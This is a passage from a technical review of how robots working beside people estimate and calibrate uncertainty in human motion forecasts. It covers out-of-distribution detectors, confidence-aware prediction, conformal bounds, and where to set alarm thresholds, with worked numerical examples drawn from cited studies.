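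Bulanti and colleagues tested how noise affects forecasts of arm movements, but only in simulation. They generated 1,000 trajectories of three joint angles for each of nine reaches, and trained one set of forecasters on clean data and another on a mixture of data with 0%, 10% and 30% random noise. Average errors were 0.01 to 0.04 radians on the clean data and 0.20 to 0.31 radians on the mixture. For a hand 60 cm from the shoulder, an error of 0.25 radians in the shoulder angle shifts the hand's predicted position by about 15 cm. Part of the increase may come from noise in the target trajectories, which no forecaster could predict.

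Noise also made it harder to tell where a reach was going:

| Starting position | Possible targets | Correct target, clean data | Correct target, mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial pose | A, B or C | 95% | 66% |
| A | B or C | 100% | 100% |
| B | A or C | 89% | 50% |
| C | A or B | 61% | 80% |

With noise, the classifier did no better than chance on reaches from B. It recognised only 15% of reaches from the initial pose to B, although it was always right when it did predict B. This is a systematic mistake, and an ensemble trained on the same data might well share it. The improvement for reaches from C is hard to explain and suggests that results from a single training run are unreliable. When the classifier could use the whole movement so far, noise also made it reach its best accuracy later on reaches from the initial pose, at 92% of the way through instead of about 68%.

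Bulanti and colleagues conclude that a robot should act conservatively until its prediction stabilises, but their test does not show that the system's confidence falls when its forecasts get worse. The noise in the test is also independent of what the camera could see, whereas a real pose estimator's errors persist and depend on what the camera can see.

### Checking whether the input is unfamiliar

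An out-of-distribution detector compares the current input with the training data and raises an alarm when the two differ too much. It does not estimate how far off the forecast will be. Engineers usually set its threshold so that only a chosen share of held-out familiar inputs trigger the alarm. They can apply the detector to, for example, the camera image, the skeleton or the forecaster's internal features.

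*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* uses two detectors for unfamiliar inputs, one for the image and one for the pose history, because errors on such inputs tend to grow faster than the predicted uncertainty. The detectors' scores depend on the networks' gradients, which measure how the outputs would change if the weights changed slightly. The image detector had an AUROC of 0.998 for separating ordinary images from pictures of tigers, and the motion detector had an AUROC of 0.986 for separating normal motion from motion with shuffled frames.

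Those tests are easy because tigers and shuffled frames don't resemble anything a worker would do. On Human3.6M, the detectors removed only 2 of 436 prediction failures. Most of the failures therefore came from inputs the detectors classified as normal, as would happen if the person changed direction after the last observed frame. The detectors are also slow, taking about 45 of the pipeline's 66 ms per forecast, compared with 5 ms for the motion forecaster.

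Another approach uses part of the observed motion as a test. De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, train an additional output network to predict the second half of an observed track from the first half. The correct answer is already known, so the robot doesn't have to wait for the future. Their score is the size of the gradient of this prediction loss with respect to the network's last layer. For a linear last layer with weights W, features φ and a squared-error loss L, it would be

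‖∂L/∂W‖ = 2 ‖error‖ · ‖φ‖

So the score grows with the error on the half that has already happened. De Vita and colleagues report that the method substantially improves detection of unfamiliar conditions on two driving datasets without changing the forecaster. If a worker twists in a strange way, the method might detect it as soon as the twist appears in the observed frames, but it cannot detect that the worker is about to abandon a normal reach.

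### Checking recent forecasts against what happened

Confidence-aware prediction adjusts the spread according to how well the forecaster has been doing. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, developed it for a small drone flying near a walking person, and Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance*, analysed its safety properties at greater length. Their model assumes that the person walks towards a known goal and prefers short routes. The probability of a step u from position x is

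P(u | x; β) = exp(β Q(x, u)) / Σᵤ′ exp(β Q(x, u′))

where Q is minus the length of the route to the goal that begins with that step. The parameter β sets how strongly the model favours direct steps. With distances in metres, a step that makes the route 30 cm longer is only 5% as likely as a direct one when β = 10, but 98.5% as likely when β = 0.05. The forecasts are therefore concentrated at high β and spread out at low β.

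The robot keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule each time it observes a step. Suppose there are only two models, a confident one and a diffuse one, and each starts with a probability of 50%. The person steps sideways, which has a probability of 0.05 under the confident model and 0.25 under the diffuse one. The new probability of the confident model is

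(0.5 · 0.05) / (0.5 · 0.05 + 0.5 · 0.25) = 0.17

A second sidestep reduces it to

(0.17 · 0.05) / (0.17 · 0.05 + 0.83 · 0.25) = 0.04

The forecast averages the two models with these weights, so it quickly widens. The predicted probability of another sidestep rises from 15% at the start to 24% after the second sidestep.

The update is slower if the person has behaved predictably for a long time. If the confident model started at 99%, three sidesteps in a row would still leave it at 44%. Fisac and colleagues therefore let the probabilities drift back towards equal between observations, which gives old evidence less weight. If a tenth of the total probability were divided equally between the two models before each update, the confident model would fall to about 11% after the same three steps.

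The test of the method used recordings of 48 walks by 16 people, with a simulated drone flying around them, and compared the adaptive method with two fixed settings, β = 0.05 and β = 10. When people walked straight to a goal known to the robot, all three performed similarly. When people walked around a coffee spill that the robot didn't know about, the adaptive method usually kept the drone further away and got it to its destination sooner. When people headed for an unknown goal, the adaptive method saved several seconds while keeping the drone about as far from them. The method assumes that people don't react to the drone, and the recorded people could not react to a simulated one. The forecaster is also a simple model of a point moving across a floor, not a neural network that predicts the motion of a whole body.

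The same update could work with a neural forecaster that gives a variance. Suppose the wrist is 60 mm from its predicted position along one axis. The probability density of this error is 15 times higher under a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 mm than under one with a standard deviation of 20 mm. If the two curves started with equal weights, this single observation would leave the narrow one with 6% of the total. However, errors in neighbouring frames are strongly correlated, so a robot that treated each one as independent evidence would change its confidence too quickly.

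Confidence-aware prediction is limited mainly because it reacts only after the person has begun to deviate. With a camera at 25 frames a second, two observations take 80 ms. *Scriboora* assumes that a limb moves at 2 m/s after an unexpected change, based on the machine-safety standard ISO 13855, so a hand would move 16 cm in that time. It would move further while the robot computes a new forecast: another 33 cm with DePOSit, which produces six forecasts a second on a desktop graphics card, but only 2 mm with MotionConformer. Neither figure includes the delay from the camera and pose estimator. Some wrong forecasts also take longer to detect, because a hand may follow the predicted path for a while before turning to the other bin.

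Other methods accumulate errors over a longer period to detect a lasting change. In driving data, Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, found that forecast errors switch between a low and a high level as the traffic situation changes, so a few large errors need not mean that the forecaster has stopped working. Their 2026 detector compares each block of recent errors with the usual pattern and adds up the differences:

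Wₖ = max(0, Wₖ₋₁ + Dₖ − ζ)

Here Dₖ measures how unusual block k is, and ζ is an allowance for normal variation. The alarm sounds when W exceeds a limit b. For example, if ζ = 0.2 and b = 1, and D rises from 0.1 to 0.5 after a change, W grows by 0.3 per block and the alarm sounds at the fourth block. With ten camera frames per block, this takes 1.6 s, which is too slow to catch a misjudged reach but fast enough to detect that a new worker moves in a way the forecaster predicts poorly.

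On three driving datasets, the 2026 detector recognised unfamiliar conditions with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.93, compared with 0.58 to 0.71 for a score computed from single frames. The comparison favours the detector because it can accumulate evidence across frames. The task was to detect a change in conditions, not individual bad forecasts. At the threshold that caught 95% of the changes, the detector also flagged 24–39% of ordinary cases.

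### Using the signals together

The signals cover different causes of error. The spread and the out-of-distribution detector can give a warning before the robot acts on a forecast. Recent errors are available only later, but they can reveal a wrong forecast even when the input looked ordinary.

| Cause of the wrong forecast | Spread | Out-of-distribution detector | Recent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
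| All networks learned the same mistake | No | Only if the input is unusual | Once the person deviates |
| The worker changes their mind | No | No | Once the hand turns |
| The worker reacts to the robot | Only if the forecaster takes the robot's motion as input | Only if the encounter is unusual and the detector also takes the robot's motion as input | Once the reaction begins |
| The tracker has a steady error | Only if the tracker reports its uncertainty | Only if the skeleton is implausible | Mostly no |
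| Unfamiliar motion has familiar features | No | If it uses other features | Once the forecast fails |

The simplest way to combine the signals is to raise an alarm if any of them exceeds its threshold, but this also combines their false alarms. If each of the three independently flags 5% of good windows, together they flag 14%. To keep the total at 5%, an engineer would have to raise each threshold, and would then miss some of the errors the extra signals were added to catch. Confidence-aware prediction avoids a separate alarm by using recent errors to widen the spread, but it still makes the robot more cautious after a harmless surprise.

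A steady tracker error can pass all three checks. If the tracker places the worker's hand 10 cm too far from the robot's arm in every frame, the skeleton looks normal and the forecasts match the tracker's later output. The robot would need an independent measurement to detect the error, for example from a second camera or a depth sensor.

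## Can the spread be turned into a bound with a stated probability?

The spread can be turned into a bound that holds with a stated probability on average. Engineers can compare the spread with the errors on held-out recordings and choose a multiplier so that, say, 95% of true positions fall inside the resulting region. For the arm at the shared table, this turns an uncertainty score into a distance to keep from the worker's hand. But the 95% is an average over all windows, and coverage can be much lower in the windows that matter most.

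### How far off the raw spread can be

*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* measured how much correction a spread can need. In the published version of its legged-robot model, the disagreement among five predictors had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the error over 100 steps (2 s). But intervals of one standard deviation, which should contain 68% of outcomes, contained only 4.6%. To contain 68%, they would have to be 6.6 times wider at one step, 31 times wider over 100 steps and 42 times wider over 368 steps.

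Two design choices explain part of the shortfall. The five predictors share 89% of their parameters, so their forecasts can differ only in how they process the shared part's output. The model also feeds their average prediction back to all of them at every step, which stops their forecasts from drifting apart. When each predictor continued from its own predictions instead, coverage at 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%. An ensemble that forecasts a person's motion frame by frame could have the same problem, although these figures apply only to this one robot.

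The shortfall grows with the horizon, so each horizon needs its own multiplier.

### Sorting the held-out errors

Split conformal prediction finds the multiplier from recordings that the forecaster has not trained on. For one joint at one horizon, it works as follows:

1. Run the forecaster on n held-out windows and divide each error by the spread for that window. A score of 3 means that the error was three times the spread.
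2. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest.
3. For coverage of 1 − ε, take the score with rank k = ⌈(1 − ε)(n + 1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score q.
4. For each new window, draw a region of radius q times the spread around the forecast position.

Suppose nine held-out windows have scores 0.5, 0.8, 1.0, 1.3, 1.6, 2.0, 2.4, 3.0 and 5.5, and the target is 80%. The rank is 0.8 · 10 = 8, so q is the eighth score, 3.0. In a new window, the wrist gets a radius of 60 mm if its spread is 20 mm, and 150 mm if its spread is 50 mm.

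If the new window is exchangeable with the held-out ones, its score is equally likely to land in any of the n + 1 places in the combined order. Therefore, the probability that the new score is no larger than the kth smallest held-out score is at least k/(n + 1). This holds even if the errors are not bell-shaped or the forecaster is poor. A poor spread makes the regions larger than necessary, but the guarantee on average coverage still holds.

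Hossain and colleagues calibrate SPARC's intervals on 512 windows. For 95% coverage with that many scores, the rank is 0.95 · 513 = 487.35, so q is the 488th smallest. The rank cannot exceed n, which limits the coverage that a given number of scores can support:

n ≥ 1/ε − 1

A 95% bound therefore requires at least 19 scores, a 99% bound at least 99, and a 99.99% bound at least 9,999. With exactly 9,999 scores, the q for a 99.99% bound is the largest score, so one unusual window sets the bound for every forecast the robot makes.

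The stated probability is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 512 independent windows, the coverage from any one set is usually between 93% and 97%. With 9,999 windows and a target of 99.99%, there is about a one in seven chance that the true miss rate is more than twice the intended 0.01%.

Overlapping windows make these numbers look better than they are. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* aims for 99.99% and calibrates on 60-frame windows from half of one Human3.6M actor's recordings. A camera at 25 frames a second produces 9,999 overlapping windows in under seven minutes, but 9,999 windows with no frames in common would take 6.7 hours. If this actor's recordings are about as long as the test actor's, half of them contain only about 400 non-overlapping windows, which by themselves could support at most 99.75%.

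### What the percentage counts

The same system predicts 13 joints at 10 time steps, up to 0.4 s ahead, so every forecast has 130 regions. If each region has its own multiplier, the 99.99% guarantee applies to each region separately. To cover the whole motion at once, one can score each held-out window by its worst joint and time step and use the resulting multiplier for all 130 regions. The table compares both versions with regions calculated by assuming a bell curve. The results are for the Human3.6M test actor, and the radii are calculated from the published median volumes.

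| Regions with a 99.99% target | Joint positions outside | Forecasts with any joint outside | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, no conformal step | 0.68% | 18% | 14 cm |
| One multiplier per joint and time step | 0.016% | 1.3% | 28 cm |
| One multiplier for the whole motion | 0.0001% | 0.046% | 46 cm |

The bell-curve regions miss 68 times as often as they should. The conformal step removes most of that excess, but one forecast in 77 still has at least one joint outside its region. Covering the whole motion reduces this to about one in 2,200, but the region around the worker's hand is then a sphere with a radius of 46 cm, which would contain both bins at the table.

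Both conformal versions still miss their targets, by factors of 1.6 and 4.6. This could be because the test actor is a different person from the calibration actor, or because there were few independent windows to calibrate on. The researchers also excluded test movements faster than 2 m/s, because they were comparing their regions with a safety standard that assumes this maximum speed. Sudden movements are probably the most likely to leave a region, so the true miss rates could be higher.

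The Bonferroni correction is another way to cover a whole motion. It divides the permitted misses among the regions. To cover all 130 at once with 95% probability, each needs 99.96%, which requires at least 2,599 held-out windows, compared with 19 for the worst-case score. It also makes the regions larger than necessary, because it allows for the case where misses never coincide, while a misjudged reach usually puts several neighbouring joints and time steps outside their regions together. A copula, a function that combines separate probability distributions into a joint one, can model how often misses coincide and keep the regions smaller. Zhou et al., in *Conformalized Adaptive Forecasting of Heterogeneous Trajectories*, construct bands that cover the entire path of a moving object with a chosen probability.

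### Regions of codes and regions of space

*Uncertainty-aware calibrated 3D human motion forecasting with latent conformal prediction* (Ma, Li and Liang, 2026) applies a copula-based conformal step to forecasts of human motion. Like ProbHMI, its model predicts a distribution over the codes of an invertible network. The conformal step calibrates this distribution, so the resulting regions contain codes rather than positions in the room.

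*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* objects that a guarantee for codes does not carry over to the space where collisions happen. As evidence, it cites a coverage of 0.793 for poses on Human3.6M, which it attributes to Ma and colleagues, against a target of 0.95. By that figure, 21% of the poses fall outside the bound, about four times the intended 5%.

The objection is right in practice, but because the network is invertible, a region of codes has the same coverage as the corresponding set of poses. Coverage can fall when someone replaces that set with a simpler shape. For example, if the elbow angle is uncertain by 30° in each direction, the end of a 30 cm forearm traces an arc, and a straight line between the ends of the arc passes 4 cm from its middle. Coverage can also fall because the test people move differently from the calibration people. The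 0.793 alone doesn't show which of these happened, but for a robot the remedy in either case is to measure the errors in millimetres and calibrate on those.

### How an average hides the risky windows

Suppose that the regions contain the worker's wrist in 97.8% of windows for nine tenths of the recording, but in only 70% of the riskiest tenth. The overall coverage is

0.9 · 97.8% + 0.1 · 70% = 95.0%

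The bound holds at its stated probability across all windows, but in the riskiest tenth of them the hand is outside its region 30% of the time, and those windows account for 60% of all misses. Dividing errors by the spread prevents this only if the spread grows in proportion to the error. If the spread doubles while the error quadruples, the regions will be too small in hard windows and too large in easy ones.

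*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* found a similar pattern in a legged robot. On recordings the models had not seen, using a separate multiplier for each horizon gave 67% coverage at 100 steps, against a target of 68%. But coverage on individual stretches of movement at individual horizons was within ten percentage points of the target in only 72 of 180 combinations.

A robot's builder would like conditional coverage, meaning 95% coverage in every kind of situation. No method can guarantee this for every possible input from a finite recording without further assumptions, because most exact situations occur at most once. However, a method can guarantee 95% coverage within a few broad groups of situations.

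Calibration in bins does this by sorting the held-out windows into bins by uncertainty score and computing a separate q for each bin. Each new window then gets the q of its bin. In the example, the riskiest tenth would get a larger multiplier and the other windows a smaller one, and the coverage would be at least 95% in each bin. Binning needs more data, however. Splitting SPARC's 512 windows into ten bins leaves about 51 in each, which is enough for a 95% target, but a bin's actual coverage could easily be anywhere from 91% to 99%. For a 99.99% target, ten bins would need about 100,000 windows in total.

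The bins also distinguish forecasts only by their spread. If a forecaster confidently predicts a reach to the left and the worker reaches right, that window falls into the bin with the narrowest spread, along with many correct forecasts. The bin can have 95% coverage overall even if every reach to the right ends outside its predicted region.

Shu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees*, instead calibrate forecasts of road traffic separately for scenarios such as intersections, merging zones and roundabouts, with one interval along the road and another across it. From these intervals, they estimate when a predicted path becomes unreliable, so that a planner could still use the part before that point. A robot at a table might do the same for reaching, fastening and picking things up from the floor, but it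 would have to recognise the activity correctly.

The forecaster predicts several possible paths, and Shu and colleagues use the error of the closest one, chosen separately for each direction. The resulting interval is sized for the best of the predicted paths. That path can't be identified in advance, so the robot's planner would have to keep clear of the intervals around all of them.

If the robot has a risk monitor, two bins may be enough, one for flagged windows and one for unflagged windows. A robot that ignores the forecast during an alarm needs a valid bound only when there is no alarm. An engineer who has already fixed the alarm threshold on other data can therefore compute q from the unflagged held-out windows alone. In the example above, if the monitor flagged exactly the riskiest tenth, the remaining windows would have 97.8% coverage, and the engineer could shrink their regions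 until coverage fell to 95%. Good ranking would thus let the arm work closer to the person when there is no alarm.

### New people and changing behaviour

Exchangeability fails when a worker moves differently from the people in the calibration data. Zhang and Carlone (2025) present *CUPS*, a method that estimates body pose and shape from video. They acknowledge that such data are not fully exchangeable and derive two practical bounds on how far coverage can fall short.

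One way to handle this problem is to treat each person, rather than each window, as one calibration sample. For each calibration worker, we find the multiplier that would have given 95% coverage on that worker's own recordings, then apply the rank rule to these multipliers. We need at least 19 calibration workers to guarantee that the resulting multiplier is large enough for a new worker with 95% probability, and the new worker must be exchangeable with them. With the seven Human3.6M actors, the highest probability we could guarantee would be 7/8, or 87.5%, even if none of them had been used to train the forecaster.

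Adaptive conformal inference avoids the assumption by changing the radius while the robot runs. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, use it for a mobile robot that moves among pedestrians. Each time the robot sees how a past forecast turned out, it updates the radius r:

rₜ = rₜ₋₁ + γ(missₜ − α)

Here missₜ is 1 if the error was larger than the radius and 0 otherwise, α is the target miss rate and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With α = 5% and γ = 100 mm, each miss adds 95 mm and each success removes 5 mm, so the radius stays level when one forecast in 20 misses. Adding up the updates over T steps gives

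average miss rate − α = (r_T − r₀) / (γT)

If no error exceeds 1 m, the radius can't grow much beyond 1 m. After 1,000 updates (40 s at 25 frames a second), the miss rate must therefore be within about one percentage point of 5%. This holds for any worker, even one who behaves unlike everyone in the calibration data.

However, this guarantee covers only the long-run miss rate. Suppose the worker's hand rests on the table 95% of the time and reaches for a bin in the other 5%. The radius could shrink during every rest and be too small for every reach, and the miss rate would still be 5%. A larger γ makes the radius react faster but less steady, so Yao and colleagues run several versions with different values of γ and favour the ones that have recently done best.

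Their robot learns to navigate by trial and error in a simulated crowd. It collided in 7.3% of test runs without the adaptive radii and in 5.9% with them as an additional input. The rate fell to 2.9% when training also limited how far the robot could enter the regions around predicted positions. Most of the improvement came with the limit, but trips took 36% longer. A version that assumed pedestrians keep their current velocity did nearly as well, with collisions in 3.7% of runs. Yao and colleagues report that their method also coped better than others when the pedestrians moved at different speeds, followed different rules or walked in groups. Collision rates don't show whether the regions had the stated coverage, and the pedestrians in these tests were simulated.

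### Training the spread to have the right size

One can also train the forecaster to get the spread right instead of correcting it afterwards. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell, 2026) does this for pedestrians' paths, using forecasters that predict a two-dimensional Gaussian for each future position. If the Gaussian is right, D², the squared distance of the true position from the mean, measured in standard deviations, follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom. About 39% of true positions then lie within one standard deviation of the mean, 86% within two and 99% within three.

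The usual training loss, the negative log-likelihood, includes the squared Mahalanobis distance, D², as a term to minimise. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues argue that this pushes the distances towards zero, whereas they should vary widely if the Gaussian is correct. Their loss instead compares the distribution of D² across pedestrians with the chi-square distribution, and adds a separate term for position error.

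The tests used ETH and UCY, recordings of pedestrians filmed from above, with forecasts up to 4.8 s ahead. For one forecaster, Social-LSTM, the regions meant to contain 99% of true positions contained about 89% with the usual loss and 94% with the new one, averaged over four sites. This is a clear improvement, but about 6% of true positions still fell outside the regions, when only 1% should have. For another forecaster, DSTIGCN, the new loss reduced the average gap between stated and actual coverage from 11 to 6 percentage points when the training and test data came from the same site, and from 20 to 15 at sites absent from the training data.

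The new loss had a mixed effect on a robot's planning. The researchers placed a simulated robot among the recorded pedestrians and compared the two losses in 16 pairings of forecaster and site. The new loss raised the share of successful trips in ten pairings, lowered it in five and left it unchanged in one. The robot still collided in 7% to 21% of scenarios, depending on the pairing, perhaps partly because recorded pedestrians cannot step aside.

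Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues object that conformal prediction needs calibration data in addition to training and test data, which is hard to set aside from small recordings, and that it does not improve the underlying uncertainty estimate. The second objection is strong for a monitor, since multiplying every spread by the same q does not change their ranking. But their own 94% shows why a check on held-out data is still necessary, and an engineer can train with the new loss and then apply a conformal multiplier. Their loss also pools all pedestrians, so regions that are too large for people walking straight can offset regions that are too small for people who turn.

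### Bounding the missed alarms instead

Conformal risk control extends the rank rule from misses to other kinds of loss. The loss must have a maximum value B, and it must never rise as the robot's setting λ becomes more cautious. The engineer picks the least cautious setting for which

n/(n + 1) · R(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

where R(λ) is the average loss on n held-out windows. The expected loss on a new, exchangeable window is then at most α. If the loss is 1 when a joint is outside its region and 0 otherwise, this is the same as split conformal prediction.

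A more useful loss might be the distance by which the hand is outside its region, since a 5 mm miss matters less than a 200 mm miss. Suppose the engineer caps this distance at 300 mm and wants an average of at most 5 mm. With 512 held-out windows, the regions must be large enough that the average on those windows is at most 4.4 mm. The remaining 0.6 mm allows for the limited number of windows.

The method can also set the alarm threshold directly, with a loss of 1 for every high-error window that raises no alarm. The monitor in the earlier example missed 70 of the 100 high-error windows among 1,000, so the strongest guarantee available is that no more than 71/1,001 = 7.1% of new windows will be high-error and unflagged. A 2% guarantee allows only 19 misses, because (19 + 1)/1,001 is just under 2%. The engineer would have to lower the threshold until the monitor caught 81 of the 100.

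Any score can meet that requirement if the threshold is low enough, but a score that ranks the windows poorly will raise more false alarms. A perfect score would flag 81 of the 1,000 windows, and a useless one about 810.

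## When should the alarm sound, and what should the robot do then?

An alarm for every high-error window would often stop the arm for no reason. Suppose the forecast puts the worker's hand 1 m from the arm's planned path and is wrong by 20 cm. The hand is still at least 80 cm away, so the arm can carry on. But if the gripper is about to pass 4 cm from the predicted position of the wrist, an error of 5 cm in the wrong direction means contact. The quantity to watch is the clearance that remains after the error:

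remaining clearance = predicted clearance − error towards the arm

The alarm should depend on the robot's plan as well as the forecast. The right response depends on how much time and space the robot has left.

### Errors that change what the robot should do

Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, separate errors in a forecast from errors that make the robot behave worse. In one of their driving examples, a forecaster wrongly expects parked cars to turn, which makes no difference to the robot car. In another, it expects a stopped truck to move off, and the robot car collides. They measure the harm as regret, which compares the robot's action with the best one in hindsight:

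regret = maxₐ P(a | what people did) − P(action taken | what people did)

Here P is the probability that the robot's planner would have given to an action if it had known how everyone would move. The truck collision has a regret of 0.56, and an unnecessarily sharp swerve at an intersection has a regret of 0.34. Under the usual definition, the difference in the planner's rewards, their regrets are almost equal (11.4 and 11.7).

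Regret can't trigger an alarm, because calculating it requires knowing what people did next. But it could help test a monitor. An engineer could count how many high-regret windows the monitor flags, instead of how many high-MPJPE windows, but would still have to choose the cut-off.

*ManiCast* (Kedia, Dan and colleagues, 2023) found the same problem with a robot arm in kitchen tasks, such as stirring a pot while a person adds vegetables. An ordinary forecaster was accurate most of the time but poor in the short transitions when a hand entered the arm's workspace. Because the quality of the arm's plan depends largely on those transitions, the team trained its forecaster on extra examples of them, and in one version gave errors at the wrist five times the weight of other errors.

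### A detector that watches the cost of the plan

*Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) describes an alarm for self-driving cars based on this idea. The car's planner has a cost function, whose value rises when the situation gets worse, for example because another vehicle comes close. The forecaster samples M possible futures for each nearby road user, and the planner computes the cost in each one. A moment later, the car computes the cost again from the road users' actual positions. The alarm sounds if this observed cost is at least as high as all but n of the M sampled costs.

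For the robot at the table, the cost could be how close the worker's hand comes to the robot's arm. Suppose the forecaster samples 59 futures, and the hand stays at least 22 cm from the arm in all of them. If the hand comes within 15 cm, the observed cost is higher than in any sample, and the alarm sounds. If the worker steps back and the hand ends up 60 cm away, the forecast may be off by more, but the alarm doesn't sound because the cost has fallen. Like other checks on recent errors, the detector can react only after the person has begun to deviate.

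The detector comes with bounds on its error rates. Farid and colleagues call an observed cost anomalous if it lies in the top share p of the predicted distribution of costs. The detector has only M samples of that distribution, so it can misjudge where the top share begins. A false alarm requires at most n of the samples to lie in the top share, and a miss requires more than n of them to lie there. This gives

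P(false alarm) ≤ Σᵢ₌₀ⁿ C(M, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ᴹ⁻ⁱ

P(miss) ≤ Σᵢ₌ₙ₊₁ᴹ C(M, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ᴹ⁻ⁱ

With p = 5%, M = 59 and n = 0, the bound on false alarms is 0.95⁵⁹ = 4.8%, but the bound on misses is 95.2%. With n = 6, the bounds are 97.3% and 2.7%, respectively. The two bounds always add to 100%, so only one can be useful. Farid and colleagues attribute this to their analysis rather than to the detector, which had low rates of both errors in their tests.

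An engineer can set these bounds without any calibration data, but they cover only the error from having too few samples. They don't show that a cost in the top 5% is dangerous, or that the forecaster's distribution is right.

To test the detector, they examined 2,568 forecasts in driving scenarios and labelled by eye the 3.5% in which a misprediction mattered for the car. The detector had an AUROC of 0.946, compared with 0.693 for a score that ignores the car's plan and measures how improbable the actual movement was under the forecast. On recordings of human drivers who never collided, the improbability score flagged 58.5% of the forecasts and the detector flagged about 6%.

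This is good evidence for taking the plan into account, at least in driving. However, a simple time-to-collision rule had an AUROC of 0.864 without using forecast uncertainty.

When Farid and colleagues set the detector to miss fewer than 5% of anomalies, it missed 13.9% of the cases they had labelled as harmful, mainly because a person's idea of a harmful misprediction didn't match the top 5% of costs. The best setting corresponded to roughly the top 35%.

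### Better forecasts did not make a better robot

The gap between forecast error and robot behaviour also appears in a study with real people. In *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) had 80 participants, half in Michigan and half in Toulouse, work in pairs beside a mobile robot. The participants built towers of blocks, walking between workstations around a 3.5 m square while the robot drove between the same workstations. Each pair worked with five versions of the robot. One ignored people, one assumed they would stand still, one assumed they would keep their current velocity, and two used more elaborate forecasters.

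When the forecast error was lower, the people moved more smoothly, but they and the team as a whole were less productive. People's ratings of discomfort and workload had no significant relationship with the error. Teams were more productive with the version that ignored people than with either of the elaborate forecasters.

Stratton and colleagues suggest that average error hides differences that matter to a robot. Two forecasts can have the same average error even though only one gets the person's speed right. If the robot underestimates someone's speed, it may try to pass in front of them without enough time and block their way. People also did less to avoid the robot than it did to avoid them, so the forecaster that assumed equal cooperation worked less well.

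The study's average forecast errors were between 0.93 and 1.51 m, which is large in a room of that size, so it doesn't show what a very accurate forecast would do. The robot's top speed was 0.3 m/s, which probably made ignoring people less risky than it would be for a fast arm. The study didn't test any alarms, but it suggests that a monitor isn't necessarily useful just because it lowers the average error on the windows it accepts. A better test is to run the robot with and without the monitor and compare near misses, stops and the time taken.

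### Where to put the threshold

A low threshold catches more bad forecasts and causes more needless stops. If both kinds of mistake have a known cost, the best threshold follows from them. Let q be the probability, given the score, that the forecast is harmfully wrong. The robot should slow down if

q · (cost of a miss) > (1 − q) · (cost of a needless slowdown)

Suppose a needless slowdown wastes 3 seconds of work, while a miss wastes 30 seconds because a separate safety system stops the arm and someone has to restart it. The robot should then slow down whenever q is above 3/33, or 9%. Most alarms near this threshold will be false, but slowing down still wastes less time on average than carrying on. This calculation requires a calibrated probability, so a score that only ranks the windows must first be converted into one using held-out data.

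The calculation works because both losses are measured in seconds. If a missed alarm can result in a broken wrist, there is no agreed way to weigh the injury against lost production.

Farid and colleagues' driving results show how wide the choice can be. Their combined versions use four tests: their own detector, two statistical tests for rising cost, and a check for whether the other road user could cause a collision if they tried. The counts below come from applying the published error rates to the roughly 90 harmful and 2,478 harmless forecasts.

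| When the alarm sounds | Harmful cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| All four tests agree | 55 (61.6%) | 37 (1.5%) |
| Their detector, set to limit false alarms | 26 (28.8%) | 84 (3.4%) |
| Their detector, set to limit misses | 12 (13.9%) | 104 (4.2%) |
| Their detector, best threshold on the test data | 7 (7.9%) | 208 (8.4%) |
| Any of the four tests | 8 (8.7%) | 377 (15.2%) |

Even at the best threshold, about five alarms in seven are false, because harmful cases are rare. The measured error rates are somewhat optimistic, because the threshold was chosen on the same data used to measure them.

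Alarms that sound earlier also tend to be false more often. Kedia and colleagues played back nine recorded movements towards the pot and measured how much sooner the arm stopped stirring when it used a forecast instead of the person's current position. A forecaster that assumed constant velocity stopped the arm 368 ms sooner but had a false-detection rate of 67%. Their own forecaster stopped it 247 ms sooner with no false detections, and the version with extra weight on the wrist stopped it 290 ms sooner with a rate of 11%. With nine movements, 11% is a single case, so the last two forecasters are hard to tell apart. The constant-velocity forecaster's higher false-detection rate is clearer.

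An engineer can also set a limit in advance on only one of the two error rates. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which monitors robots for failures in their own tasks, limits false alarms. It averages the scores of recorded successful runs at each moment and sets a threshold above the average, high enough that at most a chosen share of new successful runs will cross it. The threshold varies over the run, which could suit assembly work. If the score always rises when the worker reaches for the next part, the threshold can rise then too. The guarantee assumes that new runs are exchangeable with the recorded ones, and it doesn't limit missed failures.

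*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) limits misses instead. The probability of missing a fault is at most

δ + 1/(N + 1) + TV

where δ is the chosen tolerance, N is the number of recorded faults used for calibration, and TV measures how far conditions in use differ from those in calibration, from 0 (identical) to 1. With δ = 5% and 19 recorded faults, the bound is 10% under identical conditions, and 99 faults would lower it to 6%. A difference of 0.1 in conditions adds another ten percentage points. The last term is the hard one for a robot near people, because nobody knows how large it is when a new worker arrives.

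### Why one high score should not stop the arm

The score may jump for a single frame because the tracker misplaced an elbow, or it may hover around the threshold. An arm that reacted to every crossing would jerk between stopping and starting. A persistence rule requires the score to stay high for a while before the alarm sounds. Lou and colleagues, for example, require three crossings in a row. Farid and colleagues' detector sounds the alarm after a single anomaly, and they leave a persistence rule to future work.

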